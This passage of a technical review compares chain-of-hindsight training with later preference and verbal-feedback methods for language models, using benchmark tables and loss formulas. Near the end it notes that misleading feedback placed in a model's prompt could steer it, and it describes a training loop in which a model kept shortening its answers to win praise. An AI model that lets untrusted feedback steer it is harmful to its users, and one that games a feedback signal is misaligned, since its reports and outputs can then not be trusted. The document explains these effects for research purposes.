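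The scores give no sign that CoH damages a model's general ability, which is the more useful finding for someone deciding whether to use it. It is unclear which recipe produced them, because the table is the same in versions of the paper that specify different recipes, including different masking rates. Liu and colleagues took the figures for untuned GPT-J from its developers instead of running the tests themselves, so small differences from that column could also reflect differences in testing. The table has no column for RLHF, the method for which Ouyang and colleagues had reported the problem.

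## What later comparisons found and which methods followed

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), of Peking University and Alibaba, ran the most direct later test of CoH in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They introduced a rival method, preference ranking optimization (PRO), and used CoH as a baseline. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the original HH pairs with each method, then scored the answers on a scale up to 100 with a separate reward model not used in training. They also measured BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

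| | Reward, all prompts | Reward, harmlessness prompts | BLEU, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA-7B | 38.94 | 51.16 | 13.13 |
| CoH | 45.00 | 45.47 | 24.06 |
| SFT | 48.83 | 55.96 | 21.80 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 55.05 | 21.19 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 54.43 | 22.62 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 62.96 | 21.54 |

CoH scored six points above the untuned model, while SFT on the same data scored ten points above it. About three quarters of the gap between CoH and SFT comes from the harmlessness prompts, where CoH scored below even the untuned model. On the three helpfulness subsets, CoH trailed SFT by only 0.5 to 2.3 points. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' raters had given CoH its widest lead over RLHF in dialogue on harmlessness. The low harmlessness score in the later comparison may be due to rejected answers to harmful requests, many of which are themselves harmful. CoH trains a model to write these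 answers under an unfavorable label, and a model that hasn't fully learned the labels may also write some of them under a favorable one.

CoH had the highest BLEU score, as it had the highest ROUGE scores in its own paper's tests. But the reward model scored its answers below SFT's, so overlap with a reference is again a poor guide to quality.

Song and colleagues had more reason to tune PRO than CoH, and CoH has many settings they could have gotten wrong, such as how much pretraining text to mix in. Their RLHF model also barely beat SFT, which suggests another weak RLHF baseline. But SFT is hard to get wrong, and a method meant to learn more from the same pairs should beat it.

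The quality of the data mattered at least as much as the method. When Song and colleagues added an answer from ChatGPT to each pair, CoH's score rose to 55.58, slightly above PRO's score with the original pairs. The other methods also improved, and CoH still came last among the fine-tuned models.

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also report 45.00 for CoH in *CLHA*, but they evidently copied the result from Song and colleagues, so their paper adds no independent evidence about CoH. All 20 of their figures for CoH match Song and colleagues' to the second decimal place, as do their figures for SFT, RLHF and PRO, and separate training runs would not agree so exactly.

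One HH example shows a weakness in CoH's labels. A user asks how to make an omelet. The preferred answer is only a question about what kind of omelet the user wants, and the rejected one is a remark that omelet making "involves both physical and social activity". CoH would call the first "a good answer", although it is only the less bad of the two. Fang and colleagues use a reward model to find such cases and leave them out of the SFT part of their training. Without this rescoring, their method's score fell from 57.72 to 55.48.

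### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, shares CoH's aim of learning from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for RLHF's ideal model, π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for question x add up to 1. The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. DPO puts the language model's own probabilities into that loss:

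$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. This requires a frozen copy of the starting model, but no reward model or sampling.

DPO is nearly as simple as CoH but keeps RLHF's ideal target, so unlike CoH and SFT, it can in principle produce better answers than the average preferred one. Consistent with this, DPO beat SFT by 3.9 points and CoH by 7.8 in Song and colleagues' results.

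PRO also compares answers directly. It scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and trains the model so that the best answer scores above the others, with an SFT term to keep the text fluent. With more than two answers, it repeats the comparison for the second-best answer against those ranked below it, and so on.

### Learning from written criticism

A written comment can identify what was wrong with an answer, whereas a preference label only indicates which answer was better. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training on such comments, which they call judgments, and proposed their own method, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT).

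One of their baselines, "Hindsight", places the judgment next to the instruction and trains the model to produce the answer that received that judgment. They mention CoH when describing this family of methods, but in the experiments they credit the baseline to Zhang and colleagues, who developed HIR. The baseline uses one answer and one judgment at a time instead of a chain, so it tests only CoH's labeling idea.

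For instruction following, Xu and colleagues used 1,317 written judgments. They measured the results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. The scores are the percentage of comparisons won:

| | Starting from LLaMA2-13b | Starting from LLaMA2-chat-13b |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.87 | 81.09 |
| Hindsight | 10.22 | 36.67 |
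| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 4.01 | 79.31 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 |

Hindsight was the best baseline for the base model, though far behind CUT, and it made the chat model much worse. Xu and colleagues blame the use of unsatisfactory answers as training targets, which risks teaching the model to write more of them. Their results support this explanation. Another baseline, which trained the model first on the original answers and then on predicting the judgments, lowered the chat model's score to 33.21, while training on revised answers did little harm.

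The instruction-following data was poorly suited to Hindsight because it contained no satisfactory answers with positive judgments, so the model had no examples of what should follow a favorable judgment. CoH's training data includes both favorable and unfavorable labels. Hindsight did much better on summarization, where the data included satisfactory summaries and was about eight times larger. It raised the chat model's ROUGE score from 23.44 to 37.46, compared with 40.12 for CUT.

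CUT is designed to find the faulty words in a bad answer. It calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the real criticism in the context and once with invented praise. If the criticism makes a token much more likely, CUT treats the token as faulty and lowers its probability, while training on the other tokens as usual. When Xu and colleagues applied unlikelihood training to every token of the bad answers, training failed to converge. That may help explain why unlikelihood training did so poorly in the CoH paper, where it penalized whole answers.

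### Chains of attempts in control tasks

*Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (Liu and Abbeel, 2023) applied the chain to simulated robots. Its model, the Agentic Transformer, trains on up to four recorded attempts at a task, sorted from the lowest total reward to the highest. Each attempt's target is the highest total reward in the chain, and a marker at the end of the attempt shows whether it reached that target. The model learns to predict the actions in the last attempt. When used, it makes several attempts in a row with the earlier ones still in its context.

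This paper has the clearest evidence that a model can learn from chains of attempts. The experiments used D4RL, a collection of recordings with many near-expert attempts, and ExoRL, a collection with varied but mostly poor ones. Lengthening the training chain from one attempt to four raised the average score from 80.26 to 85.21 on D4RL and from 46.45 to 83.02 on ExoRL. Shuffling the attempts lowered the scores to 29.78 and 17.25, so the gains depended on ordering the attempts from worst to best.

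In the same paper, training on every attempt in a chain, instead of only the last and best, lowered the scores to 78.88 and 73.88. This is a reason to try computing CoH's loss on only the last and best answer, although robot actions and written answers may differ in this respect.

Liu and Abbeel describe the Agentic Transformer's results as competitive with standard reinforcement learning, which is fair for D4RL but wrong for ExoRL. On D4RL, a strong algorithm called TD3+BC averaged 84.83. The Agentic Transformer was scored on the best of four attempts, and with only one attempt it averaged 81.48. On ExoRL, TD3, another standard algorithm, averaged 585.19, about seven times the Agentic Transformer's 83.02.

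### Free-form feedback as the label

For language models, the next step was to replace CoH's fixed phrases with real comments, as in imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A person criticizes an answer, a model writes several revisions, and another model selects the one that best follows the criticism. The original model then trains on the question and the selected revision, without the criticism. In its developers' summarization experiments, ILF beat SFT on human-written summaries, but generating 64 summaries and choosing the best with a reward model did better than ILF.

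ALT, a 2024 method, keeps the comment in the context during training. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), this lets the model learn how a particular criticism leads to a particular correction.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, developed the idea furthest. Their feedback-conditional policy takes a question x and a comment c, and learns to write an answer that would receive that comment. With unlimited data and capacity, the probability of an answer y would be

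$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and p(c | x, y) is the probability that a judge would write comment c about the answer. CoH's ideal target is the special case in which the comment is "this answer won its comparison".

Comments that judge each answer on its own, rather than against another, can raise the best result that training could achieve. In the earlier example, perfect training on pairs raised the share of acceptable answers only from 50% to 75%. If a judge praises every acceptable answer and no others, a perfectly trained model asked for a praised answer would always give an acceptable one.

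Luo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and trained it in two stages:

1. In the offline stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question. From questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers, the researchers took one of each, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on them. The model then trained on both answers, each with its comment placed before the question.
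2. In the online stage, the researchers gave the model a favorable comment and a question, and it wrote new answers. GPT-5-nano commented on these, and the model trained on each answer with the comment it had actually received, which could differ from the one requested.

The second stage relabels failures much as hindsight experience replay does. If an answer was meant to earn praise but received criticism, it becomes an example of an answer that deserves criticism.

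Luo and colleagues compared the method with rejection sampling fine-tuning and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains only on the model's correct answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and favors those that score above the group's average. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

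| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

As in Song and colleagues' comparison, offline training on good and bad answers with labels did slightly worse than training on the good ones alone. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online stage, which CoH doesn't have.

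The final result is effectively a tie with GRPO. The 0.3-point lead in mathematics is much smaller than the 3.4 points Luo and colleagues gained by using larger batches of questions with four updates per batch. GRPO's rewards also came from GPT-5-nano's scores, so that both methods had the same source of feedback. In mathematics, a program can usually check the answer, and GRPO might do better with that more reliable signal.

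The model learned to use the comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it answered 68.5% correctly when asked for answers that would draw a fully positive comment, and 17.1% when asked for answers that would draw a fully negative one. When the comment was about unnecessary code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% for the positive comment.

In the online stage, when the requested feedback included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received praise for them and trained on them, so its answers kept getting shorter. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length from the requests. They also tried replacing comments in the style of a professional reviewer with casual ones in the style of ordinary users, which lowered average math accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8% in their default setup.

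### Methods from 2026 that need no label at use

A model trained with CoH or by Luo and colleagues' method needs a favorable label in its prompt. Several methods from 2026 use the feedback only during training. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model answer a question x and collect feedback f, such as an error message from running its code. The same model then recalculates the probabilities for each token of its answer y with the feedback in its context. Training makes the model without feedback match these revised probabilities by minimizing

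$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the training changes only the first of them. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The revised probabilities differ mainly where the code sets the end of the range, so the training corrects that part and leaves the rest alone.

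On recent competitive programming problems, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Training the model on successful answers it wrote after seeing feedback, an approach close to ILF, reached 42.7%. The method did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much as CoH lagged behind SFT in small models.

Hübotter and colleagues also ran into a version of CoH's copying problem. When they included the original answer in the context along with the feedback, the model stuck too closely to that answer, and accuracy after training was 44.5%, compared with 48.3% when they left the answer out.

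Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested an assumption behind CoH's chains, that learning to improve on an earlier answer also improves the first one. (This is Yuda Song, not PRO's Feifan Song.) They used GRPO to train a model to answer, read criticism and answer again. On a set of logic puzzles, its first answers were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO on single answers. When they trained the model to give its improved second answer straight away, accuracy reached 80.2%. Practice at revising therefore isn't enough by itself, but chains may still help in CoH, which also trains on single answers.

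They also replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and their method did much worse. In the CoH paper, richer wording had made little difference to summaries, probably because CoH's varied templates all express the same preference, while real criticism adds information about the mistake. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that the form of the criticism matters too. Comments that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and beat showing the model a correct solution by 5.27. A correct solution differs from the model's answer even in steps the model got right, so it pushes the model to change those steps too.

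Others have extended the approach to conversations and agents. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a user's next message as feedback on the previous answer, applying the technique again to CoH's original problem of learning what people want. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026) uses the observed results of an agent's actions as feedback.

### How verbal feedback compares with reinforcement learning

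The two approaches now overlap, since most of the methods from 2026 sample fresh answers during training, as reinforcement learning does, and some also use rewards. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback eventually stops helping because a model's ability to interpret criticism levels off unless training improves that ability too. Their method trains it, and beat both reward-based training and earlier feedback methods on scientific reasoning and programming. But reinforcement learning with plain right-or-wrong rewards still worked best on hard mathematics, and when they started from a base model without instruction tuning.

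Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the original feedback they preserve. ILF, ALT and Luo and colleagues' method preserve the most, while preference methods such as RLHF and DPO reduce each judgment to a single comparison and so keep the least. Tayal and colleagues find that this loss of detail is increasingly worth accepting, because language models can now produce comparisons in large numbers. They note that no theory yet establishes when verbal feedback reduces the data needed or produces a better model. CoH is closer to the preference methods than its use of text suggests, because its phrases carry no more information than the comparisons they are based on.

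According to the survey, a model trained to act on criticism may follow it even when it is wrong. An attacker could also steer the model with deliberately misleading feedback. The drop from 68.5% to 17.1% in Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how much a comment in the prompt can change answer quality. Developers of such models should therefore control the label themselves and keep untrusted text out of it.
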